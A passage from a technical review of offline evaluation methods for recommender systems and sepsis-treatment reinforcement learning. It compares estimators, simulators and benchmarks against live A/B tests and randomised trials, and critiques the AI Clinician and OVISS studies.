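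Many papers also normalise DCG by dividing each user's score by the best score possible for that user. Jeunen and colleagues prove that this can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose item A is worth 1 to each of two users, while item B is worth 0 to one and 2.5 to the other. Always showing B gives a higher average score than always showing A (1.25 against 1). After normalising, A has the higher average (0.7 against 0.5).

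#### Models of how people scan a list

In a *cascade* model, people read from the top and stop when they find something they want, so an item's chance of being seen depends on what is above it. This is more realistic than giving each slot a fixed chance of being seen, but it can fail on a different layout. Kang (2026), in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*, reports eye tracking of 87 people choosing films from carousels, the rows of pictures that people swipe sideways on streaming services. The data contradicted all four common assumptions Kang tested. For example, people often looked at the films without reading the row's title. The rows were in random order, but the chance that someone would click a film they had looked at still varied from row to row.

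That last finding also undermines item-by-item weights, at least for carousels. The assumption behind those weights is more plausible for the feed that Jeunen and colleagues studied, where one video fills most of a phone screen and the log records which videos each user reached.

#### Grouping similar items

Kang also mentions methods that replace a huge set of actions with a coarser one. If 1,000 videos fall into 20 topics, the analyst can compare how often each policy shows each topic, which makes far more records usable. This assumes that videos within a topic are interchangeable. If the new policy is better only because it picks better football clips, comparing topics will not show the improvement.

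#### Learned reward models

A reward model avoids matching. The analyst trains it to predict clicks, runs the new policy on past visits and averages the predicted clicks for the items the policy would have shown. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for advertisements at Meta, where auctions, filters and business rules alter the ranking and nobody logs the propensities. The approach assumes that the model predicts well for user-advertisement pairs that the old system rarely produced.

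The reward model can be trained with more weight on logged advertisements that the candidate policy is more likely to choose. A classifier estimates which policy chose each advertisement. If it estimates an 80% chance that an advertisement came from the candidate and a 20% chance that it came from the old system, that advertisement counts four times in training. With several candidates, the weights are averaged and used to train one shared reward model.

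Reweighting can't help where the old system showed nothing similar to what a new policy recommends. Malmir and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and otherwise perfect models, choosing the wrong policy loses at most twice the largest share of such cases among the candidates. They propose sending candidates to an A/B test when this limit is too high. The rule is sensible in principle but very cautious. In their simulation, the share averaged 12% even for the candidates most like the old policy, which allows a loss of 0.24 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The methods using reward models lost less than 0.001.

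Deffayet and colleagues warn that if a team uses the same propensity weights for training and evaluation, a policy can look optimal regardless of its true performance.

### Simulated users

A simulator predicts how a person would respond to a page they have not seen. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted one to 64,729 sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform. Each session records the pages a shopper saw and what they did, such as scrolling, opening a product or adding it to the basket. The basic method trains a language model to predict the recorded action from the current page and the history.

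A user simulator trained on logs learns only from pages that real users reached. When it generates a session, its own actions determine the next page, so small errors build up. Suppose real users continue after each video with probability 0.90 and simulated users with probability 0.93. Real sessions would average 10 videos and simulated ones about 14.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also train the simulator on responses it generates itself. A language model reads each complete session and summarises what the shopper wanted, leaving out specific products and actions. A second model, the teacher, uses this summary to score the simulator's responses word by word, and the simulator learns to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the recorded actions. The simulator won't have the summary when it runs, so the method limits how far the summary can change the teacher's probabilities.

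Training a policy against a simulator has the same problem as Q-learning, because a search for the highest reward also exploits the simulator's mistakes. If simulated users never tire of a topic, the highest-scoring policy may repeat one topic forever, and real users would leave. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns of this overfitting and recommends that researchers test simulators as models in their own right.

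The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *SimRec* (2026), a language model simulates the user while a program learns to search, ask questions and recommend. Replacing one language model with another raised recall at 100 by 0.78 percentage points but lowered the share of correct first choices by 1.66 points. A third model improved every measure. If two policies differ by only a point, their ranking could depend on which model simulates the user.

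Simulators are still useful for testing a policy under stated assumptions. A team can simulate users who tire of repetition, vary how quickly they tire, and check whether the policy adapts. Researchers can also use simulators to test estimators, as Tang and Wiens did with simulated sepsis patients. In the simulation by Malmir and colleagues, a doubly robust estimate with the reweighted reward model identified the best policy in 90% of trials, even when the candidates differed greatly from the old policy. Importance weighting alone identified it in 60%.

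Simulated users can also help screen candidates before a live test. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) give each simulated user a daily schedule, with a place, budget, mood and reason for opening the app, and then use the simulations to choose settings for a real recommender.

### Agreement with live results

Two more studies help judge all these scores. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) compared next-item scores with live results at the German online shop OTTO. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested a quick method that uses live visitors instead of old logs.

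| Study | What went live | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmir and colleagues | Five candidate policies and the current one | Best candidate found in 24–44% of subsamples; chance gives 20% | Top two changed places in 24 of 50 subsamples |
| Wilm and Normann | One model at five settings | Higher recall went with more clicks | Higher recall went with fewer orders per click |
| Jeunen and colleagues | One new policy and the old one | Right direction in 20 of 20 comparisons | Normalised DCG tended to fall on days when rewards rose |
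| Bougie and colleagues | 55 past A/B tests | Closer rank correlation than rival simulators | Reported as a correlation, not a count of reversals |
| Zhao and colleagues | One pair of policies, replayed in eight simulators | Right direction in all eight | Simulated effect from 0.4% to 215% of the real one |
| Zhang and colleagues | 29 rankers, using live visitors throughout | Right direction in 82% | Wrong direction in the rest |

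The Meta result is the most informative about choosing between policies, because all six served real traffic. The 44% came from the same estimator that reached 90% in simulation. Accurate value estimates also didn't guarantee a good choice. Importance weighting's estimates of the policies' click rates were off by only 4% on average, but they identified the best policy least often, in 24% of subsamples. The reweighted reward model's estimates were off by 12% but identified the best policy in 40% of subsamples.

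The 50 subsamples come from one experiment, so they amount to a single case. It was also a hard case, because the reward model's estimates for its top two candidates differed by only 0.15% on average. Choosing wrongly between nearly equal candidates loses few clicks, and the best estimators lost about 0.2 percentage points of click rate, compared with 0.8 for importance weighting. Malmir and colleagues conclude that this set of candidates needed an A/B test. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) likewise recommends using offline estimates to remove weak candidates and a live experiment to choose among the rest.

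Wilm and Normann's result partly answers the critique of next-item testing. Across 26.5 million impressions, a 1% increase in recall at 20 went with a 0.9% increase in click rate and a 0.2% fall in orders per click, though total sales still rose. So recall can predict clicks, at least among close variants of one model. But the five settings lie along a single trade-off between clicks and orders, and any score that rises or falls steadily along it would also correlate with clicks. The number of impressions doesn't make up for having only five settings, and the study can't establish whether recall would correctly rank different kinds of model.

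Bougie and colleagues report evidence less favourable to next-item scores. On a live system, settings selected using normalised DCG raised the average viewing ratio from 0.521 to 0.535, while settings selected using their simulator raised it to 0.589. They give no confidence intervals and only one live result for each selection method.

The perfect record in the study by Jeunen and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks because all 20 comparisons concern the same change, which the researchers already knew was an improvement. The comparisons cover five days and four kinds of reward, but a score that always favoured the new policy would also have been right 20 times. The study also reports correlations across days, such as 0.91 between DCG and daily reactions like likes under the new policy. These show that the score is higher on days when users react more, but not that it can rank policies.

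The two main studies of simulators are hard to reconcile. Bougie and colleagues report a strong correlation between simulated and real page visits across 55 tests on a food platform. *AlignUSER* (2026), an earlier simulator from the same group, was apparently tried on the same 55 tests, so its results are not independent evidence. When Zhao and colleagues ran AlignUSER on their shopping test, it produced only 2% of the real effect. The small language model they used for it may have limited its performance. A simulator can also rank policies correctly while being far off on the size of the differences between them.

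Predicting individual actions well did not guarantee an accurate estimate of the real effect either. Two simulators in the shopping study predicted the next action correctly about equally often (31% and 32%), but one reproduced 19% of the real effect and the other 71%. Two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated the effect, at 158% and 215% of its real size. All eight simulators got the direction right, but only on one A/B test, which is weak evidence of how often they would be right on others.

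Airbnb's results are a rough guide to how much agreement to hope for. Its *interleaving* method merges the results of two rankers into one list and credits each booking to the ranker that supplied the listing. Even though it used real bookings by live visitors, it disagreed with A/B tests about which ranker was better in nearly a fifth of cases, though chance variation in the A/B tests probably explains some of these. In one disagreement, a new ranker gave up some of its most bookable listings to serve another goal. Interleaving showed a clear loss of bookings, but the A/B test found no change. Visitors had seen the new ranker's listings beside more attractive ones from the old ranker, which would not happen after a launch. Weighting old logs item by item can lead to a similar mistake, because it leaves out the effect of the rest of the list.

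## Benchmarks that let research groups compare results

In the sepsis records that Sun and Tang used, 94% of patients survived, compared with 79% in the records that Gottesman and colleagues used. A policy with an estimated survival rate of 87% would look much worse than the doctors' treatment in the first set of records and clearly better in the second. The difference in survival rates probably has more to do with which patients the researchers counted as having sepsis, and when they stopped counting deaths, than with how doctors treated the patients.

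Other choices vary just as much. Luo and colleagues describe how the developers of the AI Clinician rewarded 90-day survival, while later groups added severity scores to the reward and weighted them differently. States, estimators and baselines also differ. When two such papers each report a gain over doctors, a reader can't tell which method is better, or whether either is good. A benchmark sets some of these choices so that every group uses the same ones.

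### How far the choices move the results

Luo and colleagues published more than 17,000 evaluation runs in 2024, all using one sepsis cohort from MIMIC-III, a public database of over 40,000 intensive care patients at a US hospital. They compared four reinforcement learning methods with supervised learning, which here meant imitating the doctors, and with five naive policies, such as choosing doses at random. They repeated the comparison with rewards based on survival, on the SOFA organ-failure score and on the NEWS2 warning score. The table gives some results for the NEWS2 reward, where 0 is the best possible score. Agreement is an F1 score, which reaches 1 if a policy always matches the doctors.

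| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive policy labelled "weight" | −3.78 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Always the highest dose | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Supervised learning | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 | 0.34 |

The doctors' score was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling ranks a naive policy first, and doubly robust estimation scores every policy far above the doctors, including one that always gives the maximum dose of both fluid and vasopressor. Treating every patient that way would be dangerous, so these estimates cannot be right.

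The ranking also changed with the reward. Luo and colleagues counted how often each policy came first across their measures. Deep Q-learning came first most often with the NEWS2 reward and conservative Q-learning with the survival reward, while supervised learning beat all four reinforcement learning methods with the SOFA reward. The count includes agreement with doctors, which favours imitation, but that can't explain the wins of the naive policies. Part of the trouble was that the model of the doctors' behaviour was least accurate for actions with small probabilities, which produce the largest importance weights. Recalibrating the model, a standard remedy, made the largest weights even larger.

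Researchers should score naive policies first and distrust any estimator that ranks them above doctors. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, used this check to choose an estimator for insulin dosing, and the learned policies then scored about the same as clinicians. The check is not yet universal. Frost and Harris's 2026 baseline experiments include imitation but no naive policies, and they use only fitted Q-evaluation.

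### What simulated patients can settle

Luo and colleagues showed that the estimators contradicted each other but could not tell which was most accurate, because nobody knows how those patients would have fared under another policy. In a simulator, researchers can run the policy on thousands of simulated patients and count the outcomes. The results apply to the simulated disease, which may not behave like the real one.

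#### Learning methods and estimators in EpiCare

Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024), in *EpiCare*, generate fictional diseases with hidden states, overlapping symptoms and 16 treatments. The right treatment depends on the hidden state, which the symptoms only partly reveal. For each of eight diseases, they simulated 131,072 patients in a trial that randomly reassigns treatment at every decision, and trained seven methods on the data. They compared the results with a "standard care" policy that is given each treatment's average effectiveness and adjusts to the patient's response. Unlike a real doctor, this policy doesn't try to identify the hidden state, so beating it is easier than beating a good doctor.

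Conservative Q-learning did best. Deep Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC (which mixes value-based training with imitation) also beat standard care, but the other three methods did not. When Hargrave and colleagues reduced the number of patients, deep Q-learning beat standard care with the fewest, 2,048. The largest real trial of this design had 2,876 patients. With fewer than 256, deep Q-learning did worse than choosing at random.

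Scores also depended on the source of the data. On one disease, conservative Q-learning scored 79 with data from the randomised trial and 54 with data from standard care, where similar patients get similar treatments. Deep Q-learning's score fell from 77 to −60. Hospital records resemble the standard-care data more than the trial data, which is a good reason to prefer conservative Q-learning.

Hargrave and colleagues then checked five estimators against the policies' true scores. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in points.

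| Estimator | Imitation | Deep Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 2.3 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Per-step importance sampling | 2.3 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-step | 6.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Regression model of returns | 12.3 | 93.5 | 106.4 |

The estimators were accurate for imitation, which stays close to the recorded decisions, but inaccurate for the policies that improved on standard care. Hargrave and colleagues conclude that medical researchers cannot trust these estimators to predict performance. This conclusion is fair for the five estimators they tested, but they did not test fitted Q-evaluation, which did best in Tang and Wiens's simulated sepsis test. The table also shows errors in the policies' estimated values, not in their ranking.

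#### Rankings under noise in DTR-Bench

DTR-Bench, which Luo's thesis describes, has four simulators: chemotherapy, chemotherapy with radiotherapy, sepsis and blood glucose. Users can make each one harder by adding differences in how patients respond to drugs, then measurement noise, then missing values. In the chemotherapy task without these complications, double deep Q-learning scored 371, the highest of twelve methods. With all three, it scored 132, level with a method that had originally placed tenth with 114. The best method with a memory of earlier measurements fell from second place to seventh, although such a memory should help when values are missing.

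Individual scores in the hardest version had a standard deviation of nearly 400, so the final order means little. It is more informative that no program clearly led any longer, because a group that tested only the easy version would have confidently recommended double deep Q-learning. All these programs learned by trial and error inside the simulator, so the results cannot be used to rank offline methods or estimators.

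#### Simulators built from patient records

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) tried to get closer to real care with *ICU-Sepsis*, a simulator built from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. Its table gives the probability of moving between 716 states under each of 25 actions. They excluded actions with fewer than about 20 records in a state, whereas the AI Clinician's developers had set the minimum at five. If a policy picks an excluded action, the simulator gives it the average result of the permitted ones.

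The benchmark makes bad treatment almost impossible. A random policy keeps 78% of the simulated patients alive, the same as the estimated policy of the doctors, and the best possible policy keeps 88% alive. The benchmark can therefore test how well a program finds the best of several reasonable treatments, but not whether it would avoid a dangerous one. The 88% also comes from choosing the highest of many estimated values, so it includes some luck as well as any confounding in the records. Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from the benchmark.

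A simulator can match real patients' outcomes and still be wrong about the effects of treatment. Brady and Yeh (*ALPACA*, 2026) trained one on 1,905 participants in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. For people left out of training, its forecasts did not differ detectably from their actual outcomes, and policies trained in it beat both no treatment and a policy that imitated doctors on memory scores. But the forecasts were for the drugs those people actually took. If doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients who are getting worse, the simulator can forecast well by treating the drug as a sign of decline. A policy trained in it would then avoid the drug, even if it helps.

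In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed time steps of earlier benchmarks with a simulator in which a policy can choose when to act next. They score safety separately from effectiveness. In the sepsis version, they trained policies for groups of similar patients. Letting these policies choose their own timing lowered the average organ-failure score from 7.23 to 7.16, but it cut the share of time with safe lactate from 91% to 88%. Both changes are small compared with the variation between patients, but a benchmark with a single score would have recorded only the improvement. Each simulated patient comes from one person's record, which contains few of the treatments a policy might try.

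### Real records and randomised logs

Fixed cohorts of real patients avoid the need to simulate disease, but the true value of a learned treatment policy remains unknown. Frost and Harris describe one such cohort, MIMIC-Sepsis, which rebuilds the usual sepsis cohort from the newer MIMIC-IV database but keeps the four-hour bins. Their own insulin dataset, also from MIMIC-IV, keeps the real decision times and assigns each patient permanently to training (80%), validation (10%) or testing (10%). Fitted Q-evaluation gave the learned policies higher estimated values than the doctors' decisions, and implicit Q-learning with a discount based on real time had the highest estimates. Other groups can reproduce that comparison exactly, but they can't tell from the records whether the learned policies would do better in practice.

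Randomised logs partly avoid this trade-off. ZOZOTOWN's Open Bandit Dataset records two policies that both served real shoppers, so a researcher can estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the measured rate. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) uses these logs to test estimators, and the accompanying software to simulate problems with more actions. The measured rate is also uncertain, though. If users click on 0.5% of items, a difference of 0.02 percentage points between two policies is only about twice its standard error after each policy has shown a million items.

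The random videos in Kuaishou's KuaiRand logs allow a similar check on single choices. A second Kuaishou dataset, KuaiRec, covers fewer users and videos but records a response for nearly every pair, so researchers can look up how a user responded to almost any recommendation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses it to test estimators, with some artificial noise added to the click probabilities. KuaiRec cannot represent boredom, however, because a user's recorded response to a football clip is the same whether the clip comes first or tenth in a row. RL4RS, from the Chinese games company NetEase, covers sequences of recommendations by pairing logs from a game with a simulator fitted to them.

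| Resource | What it fixes | Is the true value known? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiCare | Diseases, training data, baselines | Yes | The diseases are fictional |
| DTR-Bench | Four tasks, levels of noise | Yes | Results cover only trial-and-error learning |
| ICU-Sepsis | States, actions, reward | Yes | Rules out bad treatment |
| ALPACA | Drug classes, six-month steps, reward | Yes | Drug effects may reflect confounding |
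| MedGym | Timing rules, separate safety score | Yes | One record behind each simulated patient |
| MIMIC-Sepsis | Cohort | No | Four-hour bins |
| Insulin4RL | Cohort, decision times, patient split | No | One hospital |
| Open Bandit | Two live policies, propensities | For those two policies | Single choices |
| KuaiRand | Random videos in normal feeds | For single choices, roughly | Few matches over a sequence |
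| KuaiRec | Responses to nearly every pair | For single choices | No effect of order |
| RL4RS | Logs and a simulator | In the simulator | Players may respond differently |

In the simulators, "yes" means that researchers can measure a policy's value for the simulated patients.

Platforms that want to release more randomised data can limit the disruption to users. *ACT* (2025) describes a system that, on a small fraction of requests, picks two random items from those already shortlisted for a user and shows them in prominent positions. This disturbs users much less than shuffling the whole list.

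### A standard that groups could share

None of these resources is enough alone, but together they provide most of a usable standard. That standard should start with shared code that turns raw records into trajectories. Running such code takes little compute; Frost and Harris, for example, build their dataset in about 12 minutes on a laptop. The code should offer several time steps and rewards, with one default version, and every paper should report results on the default alongside results on its own version.

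A benchmark should split training and test data by both hospital and year, as Zhao recommends, and test on later years at hospitals that contributed no training data. The public eICU database already covers many US hospitals, and researchers have tested a rule for starting vasopressin in sepsis patients across several hospitals.

Every medical paper should report scores for the doctors' own decisions and for the same simple baselines, including a policy of always giving the highest dose. Recommender papers should compare new policies with the current system, recommending the most popular items, and recommending at random. Each policy should have at least one estimate from importance weights and one from fitted Q-evaluation. Before using an estimator on real records, a team should test it in EpiCare or a similar simulator, where they can see its errors.

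#### Results by group

An average can hide harm to some patients or users, so the standard should require results by group. Luo and colleagues split their test patients into 12 groups by how quickly the NEWS2 score changed during the stay. In one group, whose risk fell quickly but unevenly, conservative Q-learning had an estimated score of −1.90, compared with −3.01 for supervised learning and −3.41 for the doctors. Luo and colleagues think this suggests that reinforcement learning may suit particular patients.

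I would be cautious about that result. With 12 groups and ten policies, some large gaps will appear by chance. More importantly, nobody can know on admission how quickly a patient's score will fall, and the treatment affects how quickly it falls. Groups should depend only on what is known at the start, such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity, or, for an app, whether the user is new and how often they visit.

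A report should also give the effective sample size for each patient group and state plainly when it is too small. The test set of Frost and Harris contains about 1,220 patients. If it has the same mix as the whole dataset, about 30 of them are Asian, and two or three of those died within 28 days, which is too little data for any estimator to assess survival reliably.

#### A hidden test and a record of predictions

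Public test data becomes less reliable as groups tune their methods to it. Suppose 100 teams submit policies that are all as good as the doctors, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one percentage point of survival. The top-scoring policy will appear to save about 2.5 more patients per 100 than the doctors do. Similar policies have similar estimation errors, which reduces this false gain, but repeated attempts by each team increase it.

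Simulators have the same problem. Choudhary and colleagues tuned each algorithm on the simulator they then used to score it. EpiCare makes this easier to avoid because it can generate new diseases, some of which an organiser could keep secret. For real records, a hospital could hold back its data, run submitted programs on its own computers and return only the scores, with a strict limit on attempts. This would expose tuning and reliance on local habits, but confounding common to all hospitals would remain.

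Only live results can show whether an offline estimate was wrong. Teams should therefore record their estimate in a shared register before a trial or A/B test begins and add the result afterwards, whatever it is. A few dozen such pairs would let the field measure how often predicted gains occur, which it cannot yet do. Recommender platforms could collect that many within months, while hospitals would need years.

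### Access, consent and secrecy

Data access is the first obstacle to replication. To use MIMIC-III, researchers must complete a data protection course and sign an agreement. They must then query, clean and filter the records, and small differences in how they do this produce different versions of the problem. Choudhary and colleagues spared other researchers these steps by publishing only summary tables, which anyone can download. Their university's ethics board exempted the project from review, and the creators of MIMIC-III accepted the release because there is no straightforward way to reconstruct a patient's data from it. But mistakes are harder to see in a finished table, and users cannot shorten its time step or add a missing diagnosis without returning to the original records.

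The problem of consent is harder to solve by technical means. Frost and Harris needed no new ethical approval because the records were already de-identified, but patients in such datasets usually have no say in each new use. App users have even less reason to expect that a company will publish what they watched, and a long viewing history can identify someone even without a name. A platform that plans to release such data could ask for volunteers instead of inserting random videos without telling users, as Kuaishou did. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the platform would have to report what kinds of users agreed.

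Companies also have commercial reasons to keep logs private, since the data can reveal what sells and how the ranking works. They could still share the offline prediction and the percentage change from an A/B test without publishing sales figures or individual histories. However, they might release results selectively, because a company gains little from publishing its failures. Registering each prediction before the test would at least show which results are missing.

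## Sepsis treatment: what the records predicted and what trials found

Researchers have used hospital records to learn policies for two decisions in sepsis care: how much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when to add a second vasopressor. Both policies looked better than the doctors' decisions. Large randomised trials have since tested simpler versions of both decisions and found no benefit.

### The AI Clinician

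In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used data from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one US teaching hospital. They described each patient with 48 variables in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and grouped similar steps into states. The policy chose from the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, where the highest fluid level was more than 530 mL per step. It earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died.

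The researchers built 500 versions of the policy from 80% of these admissions, each with a different clustering. They kept the version with the highest lower confidence bound under weighted importance sampling, then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The records from those hospitals didn't include 90-day outcomes, so the researchers used survival to discharge instead. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* described a system that had analysed the records of 96,000 patients, but the policy learned from only 13,666 of them.

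In the test hospitals, the doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the learned policy 84.5. If *d* is the share of patients who die, and the calculation ignores discounting, the value is

$$100(1-d)-100d = 100-200d$$

A value of 84.5 therefore means that about 8% of patients die. The actual death rate in those hospitals was 16.4%. Discounting lowers the score for any given number of survivors, so the implied death rate would probably be even lower after accounting for it. The estimate implied that changing the doses of two familiar treatments could halve deaths from sepsis. That should have raised suspicion, because Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that every attempt to develop a new treatment over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

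On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time. When a doctor's vasopressor dose differed from the policy's, it was lower in 75% of cases. Doctors gave more fluid than the policy recommended about as often as they gave less.

As further support, the researchers reported that patients died least often when their doses matched the policy's advice. The vasopressor dose matched 58% of the time, but in nearly all of these cases both the doctors and the policy chose no vasopressor. Doctors gave none 83% of the time and the policy recommended none 70% of the time, so they must have agreed on none at least 53% of the time and on an actual dose at most 5% of the time. Patients who need no vasopressor are less ill, so they would die less often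 even if the policy's doses were useless.

#### The critics and the reply

Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complained that the complexity and size of medical datasets had let many researchers work with "relatively little oversight". They examined the treatments that the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients, which a single average value can hide. Ji and colleagues later showed why this matters by describing a patient state in which the policy recommended aggressive treatment based on six survivors.

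In 2019, Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines that put the objections as questions for any such study: whether the program had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate really depends on, and whether the policy would behave sensibly on future patients. The second question is especially awkward for long sepsis trajectories, where very few patients keep any weight in the estimate. Three of the AI Clinician's developers (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal) co-wrote the guidelines, so by then developers and critics largely agreed about the weaknesses.

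In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) acknowledged Jeter's comments and gave more details of their method. They explained that the work had to bridge two very different academic communities, intensive care and machine learning. They described the system as showing how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations, which is easier to defend than their original claim that its treatments had a value "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

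The original paper had already addressed some of the criticism. It compared the policy with random treatment and with no treatment, noted that doctors would not have had some of the laboratory results in time, and recommended prospective trials. But the comparisons used the same records and the same estimator as the main result, so they could not rule out confounding. The 84.5 also warrants caution because Spear and colleagues failed to balance patients beyond the first few steps, and Luo and colleagues found that estimators can rank maximum doses above the doctors' treatment.

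### OVISS: when to add vasopressin

Later researchers studied the narrower question of when to add a second drug for septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure). Doctors normally start with a vasopressor called norepinephrine. If that isn't enough, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin, a hormone that also tightens blood vessels, but they don't define exactly when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin.

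The policy has only two actions, starting vasopressin or not starting it, so the records cover each action far better than they cover each of the AI Clinician's 25. The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table shows the results for the outside hospitals, with median values at the time vasopressin starts.

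| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA organ-failure score | 9 | 7 |
| Blood lactate, mmol/L | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Under the rule, nearly three times as many patients would receive vasopressin. This is a larger change than the difference in timing, which is only an hour. News reports nevertheless presented the rule as advice to start vasopressin earlier.

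#### The estimated benefit

Using weighted importance sampling, the study estimated that the rule would score 31 points higher than the doctors on its reward scale, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. The points have no direct clinical meaning, and the main article gives no effective sample size. Among the 628 patients from the training hospitals, the estimated difference was 15 points, with an interval of −48 to 129.

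The second analysis is easier to interpret. For each hour, Kalimouttou and colleagues checked whether the doctor's action matched the rule, then compared deaths after adjusting for the recorded differences between patients. The odds ratio for death when care matched the rule was 0.81 (interval 0.73 to 0.91). At that ratio, the death rate in the outside hospitals would fall from about 41% to about 36%, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients. Care that matched the rule was also associated with about half the odds of needing dialysis, but with no difference in the odds of needing a ventilator.

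#### The checks for confounding

The study's E-value was only 1.46, so a fairly weak unrecorded factor could account for the whole association. The E-value is about 1.27 for the end of the interval closest to no effect, 0.91. The records lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. *ABC's of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) adds antibiotic treatment and culture results to the missing factors. Antibiotic treatment could plausibly be a strong enough factor, because an attentive team may give the right antibiotic sooner and also start vasopressin sooner, and the antibiotic could be what saves the patient. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention closer monitoring as one possible explanation of their result.

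They also ran two negative controls, neither of which is very informative. The first tested whether matching care was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered block of time. It was not, but severity wouldn't affect whether the block was odd or even, so a badly confounded study would also pass.

The second control was a rule that starts vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock. This rule was not associated with death (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). It is not a true negative control, because giving everyone vasopressin early could affect survival. The result is better read as a hint, from the study's own records, that a fixed early start would not save lives.

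Reasonable changes to the design also weakened the main finding. When the researchers reduced the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 and its interval included 1. The association was no longer significant with two-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. In the Pittsburgh hospitals, which supplied most of the outside patients, adding hospital and intensive care unit characteristics gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval that just included 1.

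#### Doubts about the size of the effect

Murray and colleagues question the reward used to train the policy. It subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose, so twenty reductions offset a death, before discounting. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so starting it adds points whether or not the patient is more likely to live. Murray and colleagues suggest retraining the policy with a reward in which these smaller gains can never outweigh a death.

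They also object to the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison, such as waiting until norepinephrine reaches 0.7 µg/kg/min. All of these rules were associated with worse survival than the doctors' own decisions, but few doctors would wait for a dose that high. Comparing against a threshold of 0.25 would have been a fairer test of whether the learned rule adds anything.

The benefit is also large compared with earlier evidence. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs had a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), whereas the fall from 41% to 36% is a risk ratio of 0.88. If both figures were right, timing vasopressin better would save more than twice as many lives as having the drug at all. This is possible if doctors often give it at the wrong time, but confounding is a simpler explanation.

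One likely source of confounding is that doctors add vasopressin late because a patient is deteriorating. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes a study of records in which patients who started the drug at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often. The researchers concluded that severity at that point, not the exact timing, was the key factor. The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents the OVISS association as an effect, but in the article the intensive care specialist Natalie Achamallah warns that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

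### VASSPR: early against late vasopressin

VASSPR, a randomised trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, compared two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin. Nurses started the drug when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*).

Each hospital started with a randomly chosen strategy and switched strategies every month. Patients stayed in the group they entered even if the hospital switched during their stay. The trial included every adult who received a vasopressor for septic shock. A patient's assigned strategy depended on the month, so a doctor's worry about that patient could not influence it, which removes the main problem with OVISS. Doctors could still overrule the strategy for any patient, though standard orders and pop-up reminders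 encouraged them to follow it.

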